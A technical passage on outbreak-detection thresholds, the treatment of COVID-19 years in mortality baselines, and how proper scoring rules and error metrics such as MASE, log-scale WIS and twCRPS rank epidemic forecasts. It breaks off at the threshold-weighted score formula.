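A past outbreak can raise the threshold a great deal because it raises both the expected count and the estimated variability. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016) show this in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* with data on *Salmonella* Newport infections in Germany. They used a simple CDC method that sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven weeks, all weighted equally. The method detected a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the outbreak then raised the threshold so much that the method would have missed a smaller one straight afterwards.

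The same can happen with five years of data. Suppose that 15 of the 35 comparison weeks had 16 cases, 15 had 24, and the other five, during an outbreak two years ago, had 60. There is no trend, and this week there are 55 cases. The table shows the result with the outbreak weeks at full weight, after one round of the 1996 weighting, and with the outbreak weeks left out.

| Past outbreak weeks | Expected count | Dispersion $\phi$ | Threshold | Score for 55 cases |
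|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 25.7 | 8.4 | 72 | 0.63 |
| 1996 weights | 21.6 | 3.6 | 48 | 1.25 |
| Left out | 20.0 | 1.0 | 33 | 2.74 |

When the old outbreak has full weight, the algorithm misses the new one, even though cases have almost tripled from their usual level. Most of the rise in the threshold comes from the higher dispersion. With the 1996 weights, the algorithm detects the new outbreak, but it would still miss one with 40 cases.

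### Too much down-weighting

Many weeks have slightly high counts by chance, and reducing their weight makes the baseline too low. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues found in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012) that the 1996 algorithm raised too many false alarms, which they blamed on excessive down-weighting and the small number of comparison weeks.

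If a long series has no past outbreaks and its residuals are normally distributed, about 16% of the residuals exceed 1, and the algorithm reduces the weight of those weeks even though they are ordinary. One round of weighting lowers the expected count by 0.14 standard deviations and makes the estimated standard deviation 11% too small. An alarm that should sound in 0.5% of ordinary weeks then sounds in 1.5%. If the algorithm reduces the weight only of weeks with residuals above 2.58, the alarm sounds in 0.6%.

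The revised algorithm uses that higher limit and makes several other changes. Salmon and colleagues list the settings.

| Setting | 1996 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison weeks | Seven from each past year | The whole year, with ten seasonal levels |
| Trend | Only if significant | Always |
| Weeks with reduced weight | Residual above 1 | Residual above 2.58 |
| Latest weeks left out | 3 | 26 |
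| Threshold based on | Normal approximation | Negative binomial distribution |

The higher limit works better with the larger number of weeks. In the example above, the outbreak weeks have a residual of only 2.02 because they inflate the dispersion, which the formula divides by. With those 35 weeks alone, a limit of 2.58 would leave the outbreak weeks at full weight and the threshold at 72. Adding 200 equally quiet weeks from other seasons cuts the dispersion to about 2 and raises the outbreak weeks' residual to about 4.2. Their weight then drops to about a seventeenth of the usual weight, and the threshold falls to about 33.

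In the 2013 journal article of the same title, Noufaily and colleagues report that the revision greatly reduced the number of alarms, performed well overall and sometimes detected more outbreaks. Enki and colleagues then tested two versions of the revision, one with a negative binomial threshold and one that kept the normal approximation. To create realistic data with known outbreaks, they took up to 20 years of weekly counts for each organism and separated the unusually high counts from the rest. They then moved the excess cases forward by a year and added them back to the ordinary counts.

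Across 959 series, the 1996 algorithm raised a false alarm in 1.63% of weeks, compared with 0.76% and 0.87% for the new versions. That is about 16 false alarms a week across all the series, compared with 7 or 8. The 1996 algorithm detected 57% of outbreaks, and the new versions 51% and 53%. It was also faster to detect outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, taking 1.3 weeks on average, while the new versions took over 2.4.

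Enki and colleagues considered the reduction in false alarms worth the lost detections. The new versions also did better on a proper score that gives more weight to weeks with high counts, and Public Health England adopted the negative binomial version. Enki and colleagues acknowledge that their test has a weakness, because they separated outbreaks from ordinary counts with a model much like the algorithms under test. This should not favour one of the three algorithms over the others, but it would favour all of them over a different kind of method.

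The revised algorithm can still be poorly calibrated. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* simulated sick leave at 50 companies under 32 scenarios. In every scenario, the revised algorithm's false-alarm rate was further from the intended 2.5% than a newer model's.

### The COVID-19 years

The pandemic forced agencies to decide which recent years still represented normal mortality. At first, most used the years before 2020, but those became less relevant over time. Agencies then had to choose between a baseline that excludes COVID-19 and one that treats it as a regular cause of death.

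The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) initially left the whole of 2020 out of its baseline. Since February 2024, it has excluded only periods in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of deaths. In the monthly data, these are April and May 2020 and November 2020 to February 2021. The rule depends on the recorded cause of death, not the total number of deaths, so a month with many influenza deaths stays in. ONS fits its model to five years of data ending a year before the month being estimated, so that a new epidemic does not immediately raise the baseline.

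England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) adopted a similar method but also excluded March 2020. OHID has since paused its reports, the last of which appeared in May 2026. ONS still publishes weekly estimates.

Leaving out the worst months of the pandemic did not remove all of its effects. *Options for refining the excess mortality methodology* (UK Statistics Authority, 2024), a discussion paper for the authority's review panel, shows that the ONS expected 444,865 deaths in England and Wales in the first 38 weeks of 2024, more than the 444,099 registered in the same period of 2020 and 32,114 more than actually occurred. The fitted trend sloped steeply upwards because mortality had been low in 2019 and higher in 2020–2022.

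The length of the baseline also mattered. For 2023, a five-year baseline gave 10,994 excess deaths in the UK, while a four-year baseline gave 11,386 fewer deaths than expected. The paper advised that plausible-looking results are not a good reason to choose a particular length. In *Excess deaths*, Nafilyan (2025) of ONS planned to adjust for public holidays but did not propose a longer baseline. Under the 2024 rule, the last of the excluded months will leave the five-year window when ONS estimates deaths for February 2027.

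EuroMOMO excludes all of 2020–2022 from its baseline. The baseline therefore uses data up to eight years old and will combine years from before and after the pandemic until 2028, according to EuroMOMO's *Bulletin, Week 27, 2026* (2026).

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) now includes COVID-19 in normal mortality. *Excess mortality methodology* (2026) explains that the virus has become a persistent cause of death, like influenza, and that the previous baseline, 2013–2019, is too far in the past. The new baseline covers a moving period of about seven years but leaves out the whole of 2022, when deaths peaked, and any week from 2020 onwards in which deaths in an age group fell outside the model's 95% interval. On this baseline, Australia had 1.7% fewer deaths than expected in 2024 and 2.0% fewer in 2025.

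ABS excluded 2022 partly because including it made expected deaths in later years unrealistically high. It kept 2020, when mortality was low, because that did not produce implausible results. The ONS paper warned against this kind of reasoning, but ABS also had independent evidence that 2022 was unusual, such as its seasonal pattern.

ABS took its model from *Real-time monitoring of excess mortality under a new endemic regime* (Kandula, de Blasio and LeBlanc, 2025). The model is designed to handle pandemic years without removing them. In the paper's tests, keeping those years mainly made the expected number of deaths more uncertain, which is reasonable if nobody knows how soon another such year will come.

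### Why a baseline makes a poor forecast

In the 35-week example, 20 cases is a good estimate for a week without an outbreak, but the mean of all weeks is 25.7. Like any model trained without peaks, the baseline predicts too few cases on average, and it would underpredict every outbreak week by 40 cases. The alarm threshold of 33 would also be too low as the upper limit of a prediction interval, because it is meant to be a 99.5% quantile but one count in seven would exceed it.

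A forecast also needs the latest counts. If there were 60 cases last week, the persistence baseline predicts 60 this week, while the alarm system's expected count is still 20. The revised Farrington algorithm excludes the last 26 weeks so that a growing outbreak cannot raise the threshold used to detect it, but those weeks are the most useful for predicting the next counts.

Even without an outbreak, a more accurate forecast can be a worse baseline. Suppose mortality rises by 2% every year. A model that extends the trend predicts each rise and shows no excess deaths, while a comparison with the previous year's level shows an excess of about 2% every time. The UK Statistics Authority paper notes that extending the trend gives the smallest expected squared error under the model but could miss a gradual decline in public health.

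A seasonal curve can forecast well when outbreaks add little to the total. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) used monthly death rates from 25 European countries to test three models based on Serfling's. The most accurate model combined a flexible trend with a fixed seasonal shape. Cases of an infectious disease can double within days, but national deaths from all causes seldom double from one month to the next.

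## Why dropping observed extremes can reverse a ranking

Excluding observations from an error metric can change which forecast scores best. A model that never predicts outbreaks can score best if the metric leaves them out, and so can a model that always predicts them if the metric covers only outbreaks. Both problems arise because the filtered score no longer reliably rewards honest forecasts.

### Proper scores

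A score $S(F,y)$ gives a penalty to a forecast distribution $F$ when the count turns out to be $y$. Suppose a forecaster believes that the count $Y$ follows a distribution $G$. The score is proper if, for every $F$ and $G$,

$$E_G[S(G,Y)] \le E_G[S(F,Y)],$$

where $E_G$ is the average over counts drawn from $G$. The forecaster then cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than $G$. If every other report has a strictly worse expected score, the score is strictly proper.

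Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. For an event that either happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), the Brier score of a forecast probability $p$ is $(p-y)^2$. If an outbreak has a 40% chance, forecasting 0.4 has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, while forecasting 0 has an expected score of 0.40. The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is not proper. Its expected value is 0.48 for the honest forecast and 0.40 for a forecast of 0, so forecasters would get the best expected score by giving the outbreak no chance of happening.

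For single-number forecasts, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls the corresponding property consistency. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

All these guarantees rely on averaging over every count that could occur, and filtering by value removes some of those counts.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, examine what happens when people judge forecasts only by extreme events. Their argument has four steps:

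1. The public tends to ask how good the forecasts were only after a disaster. For example, an Italian court convicted six scientists in 2012 for failing to warn people before the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.
2. Scoring only the extreme cases ranks forecasters in the same order as multiplying each score by a weight $w(y)$ that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. The number of extreme cases is the same for every forecaster, so dividing by it doesn't affect the order.
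3. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.
4. Forecasters who expect to be judged in this way therefore do best to exaggerate the chance of a disaster, and honest forecasters may lose to those who always predict one.

The third step, which Lerch and colleagues take from earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, has a short proof. Let $g$ be the true probability density of the outcome and $S_0$ a proper score. The expected weighted score of a forecast $F$ is

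$$\int w(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,g(y)\,dy = c\int S_0(F,y)\,g_w(y)\,dy, \qquad g_w(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c},$$

where $c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz$. Apart from the constant $c$, the right-hand side is the ordinary expected score in a world where outcomes follow $g_w$ instead of $g$. Because $S_0$ is proper, the best forecast is $g_w$. It equals $g$ only if the weight is the same for all outcomes that can occur.

If the weight is a mask, $g_w$ is the distribution of the kept values. The forecast with the best filtered score is therefore the one a sufficiently flexible model would learn from a filtered loss.

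Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, and $\mu$ varies between outcomes with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution and always predicts its mean, 0. The extremist knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it. The table shows each forecaster's mean squared error and continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for whole distributions.

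| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but lower than the perfect forecaster's on the top 5%. The ranking also reverses under the CRPS, so asking for full distributions does not prevent the problem. Using the WIS, which Bracher and colleagues describe as an approximation of the CRPS, does not prevent it either.

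The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. Most of them are high partly because $\mu$ was high and partly by chance, and no one can forecast the chance part. In this simulation, the perfect forecast for an outcome of $y$ averages $y/3$, so in these cases it is about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's forecast is about 1.1 too high.

Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster ranks first again when $\mu$ accounts for enough of the variation. For squared error, this happens when chance makes up less than about 61% of the variance, close to the two thirds in their example. But smaller exaggerations would still help. Even if chance made up only 10% of the variance, adding anything up to 0.4 to the perfect forecast would improve its score on the top 5%. Epidemics are harder to predict further ahead, so the distortion is probably worse at four weeks than at one.

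### Leaving outbreaks out

Filters for surveillance counts usually drop the highest values instead. The proof also covers this case, in which high counts have a weight of 0 and all others have a weight of 1.

Suppose that after a warning sign, such as a jump in the share of positive tests, the next week has 100 cases with probability 0.4 and 10 cases otherwise. Forecasting the mean, 46, gives an expected squared error of 0.4 × 54² + 0.6 × 36² = 1,944, and forecasting 10 gives 0.4 × 90² = 3,240. If an evaluator drops the weeks with 100 cases, the error is 1,296 for the forecast of 46 and 0 for the forecast of 10, so the ranking reverses.

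The ranking by WIS also reverses. When each forecast consists of a median and a single 80% interval, an honest forecaster reports a median of 10 and an interval from 10 to 100. Another rules out an outbreak and reports 10 for the median and both ends of the interval.

| Forecast after the warning sign | Squared error, all weeks | Squared error, outbreaks dropped | WIS, all weeks | WIS, outbreaks dropped |
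|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for an outbreak | 1,944 | 1,296 | 18 | 6 |
| Rules one out | 3,240 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Gneiting shows that when squared errors are weighted by a function of the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted error is the weighted mean of the outcomes. Here that is the mean of the kept weeks, 10.

Adding uneventful weeks to the evaluation doesn't correct the ranking. If two models' forecasts differ only after a warning sign, adding the other weeks brings their average scores closer together but leaves their order unchanged.

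The ranking depends on how much the forecasts' errors differ in the dropped weeks. The forecast of 46 has a squared error 1,296 higher than the forecast of 10 in each ordinary week, but 5,184 lower in each outbreak week. Its total error over all weeks is therefore lower if outbreaks follow more than one warning in five. Dropping the outbreak weeks leaves only the weeks in which it does worse, so it ranks second however often outbreaks occur.

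Dropping zeros has the opposite effect. The county from the section on training has no cases in 60% of weeks and 5 cases in each of the others. Forecasting the mean of 2 gives an expected squared error of 6, and forecasting 5 gives 15. Without the zeros, the errors are 9 and 0.

Forecasters can exploit the scoring without meaning to. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best filtered score will tend to choose a version that does not respond to warning signs, even if every version was an honest attempt.

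Some common metrics include every outcome but give some more weight than others. Absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the observed count, which gives small counts more weight. Suppose the warning sign were more reliable and an outbreak followed it 80% of the time. Forecasting 100, the median, would minimise the expected absolute error, but the expected percentage error would be 180% for a forecast of 100 and only 72% for a forecast of 10. Forecasting 100 would have the lower expected percentage error only if an outbreak were more than 91% likely.

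In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had about one eighteenth the mean percentage error of a forecaster who knew the process and predicted the true mean each day. Percentage error is also undefined when the count is zero, so people who use it for surveillance counts often have to leave out zeros.

### Why good forecasts look too low in outbreaks

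After the warning sign, the forecast of 46 is 54 cases too low in every outbreak week and 36 too high in every other week. These errors average to zero over all these weeks, since 0.4 × 54 = 0.6 × 36. But someone who looks only at the outbreaks will conclude that the forecaster always underestimates.

In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) explains the same effect with supermarket sales. Even if a forecaster knows the average daily sales of every product, the forecasts for the products that sold most on a given day will mostly be too low. The forecasts for products that sold nothing will all be too high, because sales forecasts can't be negative.

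The size of the effect depends on how much the averages vary. Suppose the true weekly averages in a group of counties follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and cases occur independently. A forecaster who knows each county's average will have forecast an average of 15 cases for the weeks that had 20, and 7 for the weeks that had 4.

Tichy therefore recommends grouping weeks by their forecast. If the forecasts are right on average, weeks with a forecast of 15 will average 15 cases, and weeks with a forecast of 46 will average 46. This check can reveal forecasts that underestimate outbreaks, whereas grouping by the observed count makes both good and bad forecasts look too low during outbreaks.

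The same caution applies to judging models by a single famous wave. Lopez and colleagues documented that US case forecasts failed when Omicron arrived. The forecasts were of little use in those weeks, but that doesn't establish how often their 95% intervals failed in general. The wave hit most states at about the same time, so the many misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

### When exclusion is harmless

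So far, every count has been correct. Suppose instead that all the counts of 100 are backlogs and only 10 people fell ill each time. The forecast of 10 then matches the true number, but the forecast of 46 still has the lower error against the recorded counts (1,944 versus 3,240). Dropping the counts of 100 now gives the right ranking.

A general condition covers both cases. Let $X$ be everything known when the forecast was made, $Y$ the true count and $M$ the mask. If the kept counts are correct, the exclusion is harmless to the best forecast as long as

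$$M \perp Y \mid X.$$

In words, once someone knows what the forecasters knew, learning that a week was excluded must say nothing more about its true count. The expected score in a given situation is then

$$E[M\,S(F,Y)\mid X] = P(M=1\mid X)\;E[S(F,Y)\mid X].$$

The forecaster's choice of $F$ affects only the second factor. If some weeks remain after the exclusion, the forecast that was best before it is still best.

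Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death, relies on a similar condition. Some patients leave a study before the event happens. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the time of leaving is independent of the time of the event. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) distinguishes this from the stricter assumption that the two times are independent without taking characteristics into account.

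The weaker of the two assumptions keeps the best forecast in first place but can change the order of the others. Suppose a fifth of weeks are surge weeks that forecasters can recognise in advance. Model A has an average error of 60 in those weeks and 12 in the rest, and model B has 80 and 8. Over all weeks, A has the lower average error, 21.6 against 22.4. If half the surge weeks drop out at random, B has the lower average, 16.0 against 17.3. Counting each remaining surge week twice restores the original averages.

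Even without exclusions, a proper score does not settle how to rank imperfect forecasts, and all real forecasts are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data. But no proper score rates an imperfect forecast above the true distribution on average, as a filtered metric can.

Evaluators cannot confirm the condition from the data alone, because the true counts for the excluded weeks are usually unknown. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) describes a similar problem in comparing methods that fill in missing data. A score based only on the observed values can identify the best method only under assumptions about why the other values are missing. Evaluators therefore have to examine how each week came to be excluded.

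### Which filters meet the condition

Filtering weeks by their recorded count usually makes exclusion depend on the true count, because the recorded count normally depends on it. A filter avoids this problem if it removes only values that could not be real, such as a negative count, more cases than residents, or a national total of zero when thousands of people are falling ill each day. The interquartile-range rule does not avoid it, because it can also remove real counts.

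Excluding weeks because their counts were later revised can amount to filtering by value, even though the rule uses evidence about reporting. If first releases always contain 90% of the final count, a rule that drops weeks revised by 10 or more cases removes every week with a final count of at least 100 and keeps all the others. A percentage threshold avoids this problem unless reporting slows down when more people are ill.

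There is some evidence that reporting delays lengthen as cases or deaths rise. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* (Akhmetzhanov, 2021) compared 53 US jurisdictions in late 2020 and found that an extra 4.5 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people per week was associated with one more week of delay in reporting deaths. Because this compares places, it does not prove that delays lengthen within a place as deaths rise. The dengue study by Susong and colleagues did follow changes over time, and it linked delays to the severity of outbreaks. Cases relative to population also helped to predict final counts from early reports, but not when they left out Brazil, which had 82% of all cases.

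Dropping weeks because the latest count available to forecasters was later revised can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the first release for this week is 100 cases, half of such releases later rise to 120 while the rest stay at 100, and next week's count equals this week's final count. A forecaster who allows for late reports predicts 110 and always has a squared error of 100. One who takes the release at face value predicts 100 and has an average squared error of 200. If the weeks with revised releases are dropped, the first forecaster's average stays at 100 and the second's falls to 0, so the forecaster who ignored late reports ranks higher.

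The influenza forecasting paper *Flusion* (2024) checks its results with an exclusion of this kind, leaving out forecasts whose latest available count later changed by at least 10 hospital admissions. Such exclusions do not always affect a ranking. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) found that the relative performance of its methods for combining forecasts stayed the same with or without forecasts affected by outliers and revisions.

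Evaluators can also sort weeks by the size of their data revisions without dropping any. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) did this to compare a retrospective forecasting method from Google with CDC's combined forecast. Google's method had its largest relative advantage, a 31% better WIS, in weeks when the latest available count was later revised by a quarter or more. This helped reveal that the comparison was unfair, because Google's method could use the revised counts while the CDC forecast had to rely on the data available at the time.

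A reporting log meets the condition if the faults it records have causes unrelated to the disease, such as a power cut. But high counts can cause faults. Public Health England, then responsible for England's surveillance, left 15,841 COVID-19 cases out of its daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020. Some files of positive results had exceeded the maximum size, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid 19 undercounting*.

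Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, put the average at around 8,200 reported cases a day at the time, so the roughly 2,000 cases missing each day were a substantial share. They treat which people's records failed to transfer as a matter of chance, but when the failures happened depended on how many people tested positive. A filter that dropped every day with a logged file error would therefore tend to drop days with many cases. Because the agency identified the missing cases, evaluators could avoid the problem by scoring forecasts against the corrected counts.

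Choosing weeks by information available beforehand always meets the condition, because $X$ then determines the mask. Someone can exclude Christmas week because the holiday is in the calendar, as long as the decision does not depend on that week's count. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which teams estimate each variant's share of infections. The project scores only days that had no sequencing results available at the time, so teams gain nothing by copying observed shares. States with fast sequencing therefore probably contribute fewer days, which could affect how imperfect models rank.

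Forecasters must not be able to influence which weeks are scored. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency comparing two rainfall systems, A and B, where B's operators see A's forecast first. If the agency scores only hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's operators can raise a lower forecast to 20 mm to get an hour scored whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If it scores only hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm, B's operators can no longer influence which hours are scored, but A's operators can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

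In the earlier example, evaluators could focus on outbreaks by scoring every week that follows the warning sign, provided the sign comes from data that no forecaster controls. These weeks include the false alarms, and the forecast of 46 correctly beats the forecast of 10, with a mean squared error of 1,944 against 3,240. Threshold-weighted scores also emphasise high counts, and they remain proper because they put the weight inside the score instead of multiplying the score by it.

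## Scores that handle large and small counts without deleting them

Forecasters often leave out zeros and extreme counts because their metric handles them badly. With a different score, they can keep every week in the average. The choice of score still matters because each gives some counts more influence than others and responds differently to artefacts.

### Percentage and scaled errors

Percentage error puts large and small places on the same footing but is undefined when the count is zero. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) tries to avoid this by dividing by the average of the forecast and the count:

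$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{2\,|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of periods forecast. If the count is zero and the forecast is not, the error is 200% whether the forecast was 1 case or 1,000. If both are zero, the formula gives 0/0, so a perfect forecast of a week without cases has no score unless the evaluator sets the error to zero.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes its scale from the training data instead. With $N$ periods of training data,

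$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=N+1}^{N+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

The denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average absolute change from one period to the next, which is also the error of the one-step persistence baseline. If weekly counts changed by 10 cases on average and the forecasts miss by 15 on average, the MASE is 1.5. Zeros in the test period cause no difficulty. The denominator is known before anyone makes a forecast, so it gives forecasters no reason to change what they report.

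Artefacts in the training data usually have only a small effect on the denominator. In a year of daily counts that change by 10 a day on average, a holiday gap with the pattern 100, 0, 200, 100 raises the denominator by about 10%.

MASE can be very large for small misses in places with hardly any past cases. If a county had a single case in 100 weeks of training data, its average weekly change is 2/99, and a forecast that misses by 2 cases has a MASE of 99. In a city where counts changed by an average of 50 a week, a miss of 100 cases has a MASE of 2. The county then accounts for nearly all of the average of the two scores.

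This seems to have happened in *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets, each with several regional series, and averaged the metrics over the series. In short-term forecasts of COVID-19 in Canada, the neural network N-BEATS had a MASE of 1,112 and another network, LSTM, had 7.3, even though N-BEATS had a much lower RMSE (174 against 415). The likely reason is that counts in one or more regions barely changed over the training period, so modest errors there dominated the average MASE.

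### When most counts are zero

MASE also favors forecasting the median, as absolute error does, and the median is zero wherever most counts are zero. In the earlier county, where 60% of weeks have no cases and the rest have 5, always forecasting 0 has an expected absolute error of 2.0, compared with 2.4 for the true mean of 2 and 3.0 for a forecast of 5. MASE divides all three errors by the same number, so forecasting 0 still scores best.

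More than half of the counts are zero in five of the EpiCastBench datasets, and 75% are zero in the dataset for COVID-19 in China. Whenever a zero is more likely than not, forecasting zero gives the lowest expected absolute error, however large the possible outbreak. A model that always forecasts zero still would not necessarily have the lowest error on these datasets, because recent counts often show whether an outbreak is under way.

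Squared error avoids this because forecasting the mean, 2, minimises it, but it gives extreme counts even more influence. Asking for quantiles is usually better. Suppose one forecaster gives the county a median of 0 and an 80% interval from 0 to 5, while another gives 0 for the median and both ends of the interval. The first has an expected WIS of 1.0 and the second 2.0, so the forecaster who allows for cases scores better even though both have the same median.

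### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Forecasters can also transform the counts before scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the observed count. For a single number, with 1 added as before, the error is then

$$\big|\log(\hat y+1)-\log(y+1)\big|.$$

For a quantile forecast, the evaluator transforms every quantile and the count, then calculates the WIS as usual.

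The error depends mainly on the ratio of the forecast to the count. Forecasting 50 cases when 100 occur gives an error of 0.68, and forecasting 5,000 when 10,000 occur gives 0.69. For counts well above zero, the error is close to the symmetric percentage error even when the forecast and the count differ by a factor of two or three.

The log error also measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth of an epidemic. Suppose cases start at $y_0$ and grow at an average rate $r$ for $h$ weeks, while the forecaster expected a rate $\hat r$. Leaving out the added 1,

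$$\big|\log(y_0e^{\hat r h})-\log(y_0e^{rh})\big| = h\,|\hat r-r|.$$

On the original scale, overestimating growth produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same factor. If weekly cases double two weeks in a row, from 100 to 400, a forecaster who expected no growth misses by 300 cases. One who expected cases to quadruple each week forecasts 1,600 and misses by 1,200. Both were wrong about weekly growth by a factor of two, so both have a log error of about 1.39.

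Quantiles convert directly from one scale to the other, so an honest forecaster can submit the same ones for both. The choice of scale does change how the score ranks imperfect forecasts.

Taking the logarithm of the finished score, instead of the counts before scoring, makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues show this for a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, where forecasters would get the best expected score by reporting 0.9, which overstates their certainty.

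They compared the two scales on forecasts from seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022. The average WIS was 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths on the original scale, but 0.27 and 0.23 on the log scale. Large countries also dominated the averages on the original scale, where a tenfold higher median forecast went with a WIS about seven to eight times as high. On the log scale, small locations had slightly higher scores than large ones.

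For a single forecast target, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. When scores were averaged over many targets, the rankings differed considerably between the scales because different weeks and places dominated the averages. The Hub's combined forecast came first on both scales. One model of case numbers, ILM-EKF, did better on the log scale because its overestimates were penalized less. The Hub's baseline did worse on the log scale, partly because its intervals often reached down to zero. An interval from 0 to 100 has a width of 4.6 on the log scale, compared with 1.1 for an interval from 50 to 150.

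The log scale also gives more weight to errors at the start of a wave relative to errors near its peak. Forecasting 20,000 cases when the wave has already turned and only 10,000 occur is an error of 10,000 on the original scale, while forecasting 100 at the start of a wave when 300 occur is an error of 200. On the log scale, the errors are 0.69 and 1.09, so missing the start is worse. Bracher and colleagues argued that scores should give more weight to places and times with many cases, since they matter most for public health. Someone planning hospital beds for the peak may well agree, but the log scale is more useful for early warning. Bosse and colleagues recommend it as a complement to the original scale.

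Other studies have scored forecasts on both scales or on only one. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* added a log-scale WIS to its evaluation of COVID-19 projections for England. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) calculated the WIS on base-10 logarithms of viral activity in sewage, where a forecast that is off by a factor of two has an error of 0.30. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) chose logarithms partly because models sometimes make absurdly high forecasts while an epidemic is growing exponentially. Forecasting 100,000 cases when 1,000 occur gives an error of 99,000 on the original scale and 4.6 on the natural-log scale. The log scale keeps one bad week from deciding a comparison, but it also makes a model's dangerous tendency to overpredict less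 visible.

### What logarithms do to artefacts

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of spikes but increases the influence of false zeros. The table shows the penalty for forecasting 100 cases, with 1 or a larger number $a$ added to both the forecast and the count before taking logarithms.

| Recorded count | Absolute error | Log error, $a=1$ | Log error, $a=10$ | Log error, $a=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
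| 200 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 (backlog) | 900 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| 0 (lost report) | 100 | 4.62 | 2.40 | 0.69 |

On the original scale, the false zero produces the same error as a real count of 200. On the log scale, with the usual $a$ of 1, its error is almost seven times that of the real count, and a backlog would have to reach 10,200 cases to produce an error that large.

A false zero raises everyone's score, so its effect on a ranking depends on how evaluators combine the errors. Suppose 100 people fall ill every week, and one forecaster always predicts 100 while another always predicts 80. On the log scale, the first forecaster's absolute error is 0.22 lower than the second's in a correctly reported week and 0.22 higher in a week with a false zero, so one false zero cancels the lead from one correctly reported week. If evaluators square the log errors, one false zero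 cancels the lead from about 41 such weeks, compared with 9 if they square the errors on the original scale.

A spike distorts squared error more on the original scale than on the log scale. If the second forecaster always predicts 120 and a backlog lifts one count to 1,000, that week cancels the first forecaster's advantage from 89 good weeks on the original scale and from 24 on the log scale. Absolute errors are thus much safer than squared errors with either kind of artefact, and logarithms should not be combined with squared errors if the data may contain false zeros.

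False zeros do more harm when models are scored on different weeks. A model that happened to skip the week of the lost report avoids a penalty of 4.62, nearly as much as seven misses by a factor of two. False zeros also distort comparisons of average scores between regions, because a region with poor reporting will look much harder to forecast than it is.

True zeros can also cause problems. Forecasting 2 cases when none occur gives a penalty of 1.10, the same as forecasting 200 when 66 occur, even though a difference of 2 cases may be pure chance. A larger $a$ reduces this effect and the penalty for false zeros, but it makes the score less sensitive to relative errors in small counts. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues suggest that the added number makes little difference for counts more than five times its size, so for counts above 50 when $a$ is 10. With an $a$ of 0.001, the smallest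 places in the European data got the most weight.

Before comparing the scales, they removed the values that the Hub had marked as anomalies, so their study does not test how well logarithms work with bad data in practice.

### Threshold-weighted scores

Evaluators who care most about outbreaks can use the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), which emphasises high counts and stays proper. For a threshold $t$,

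$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

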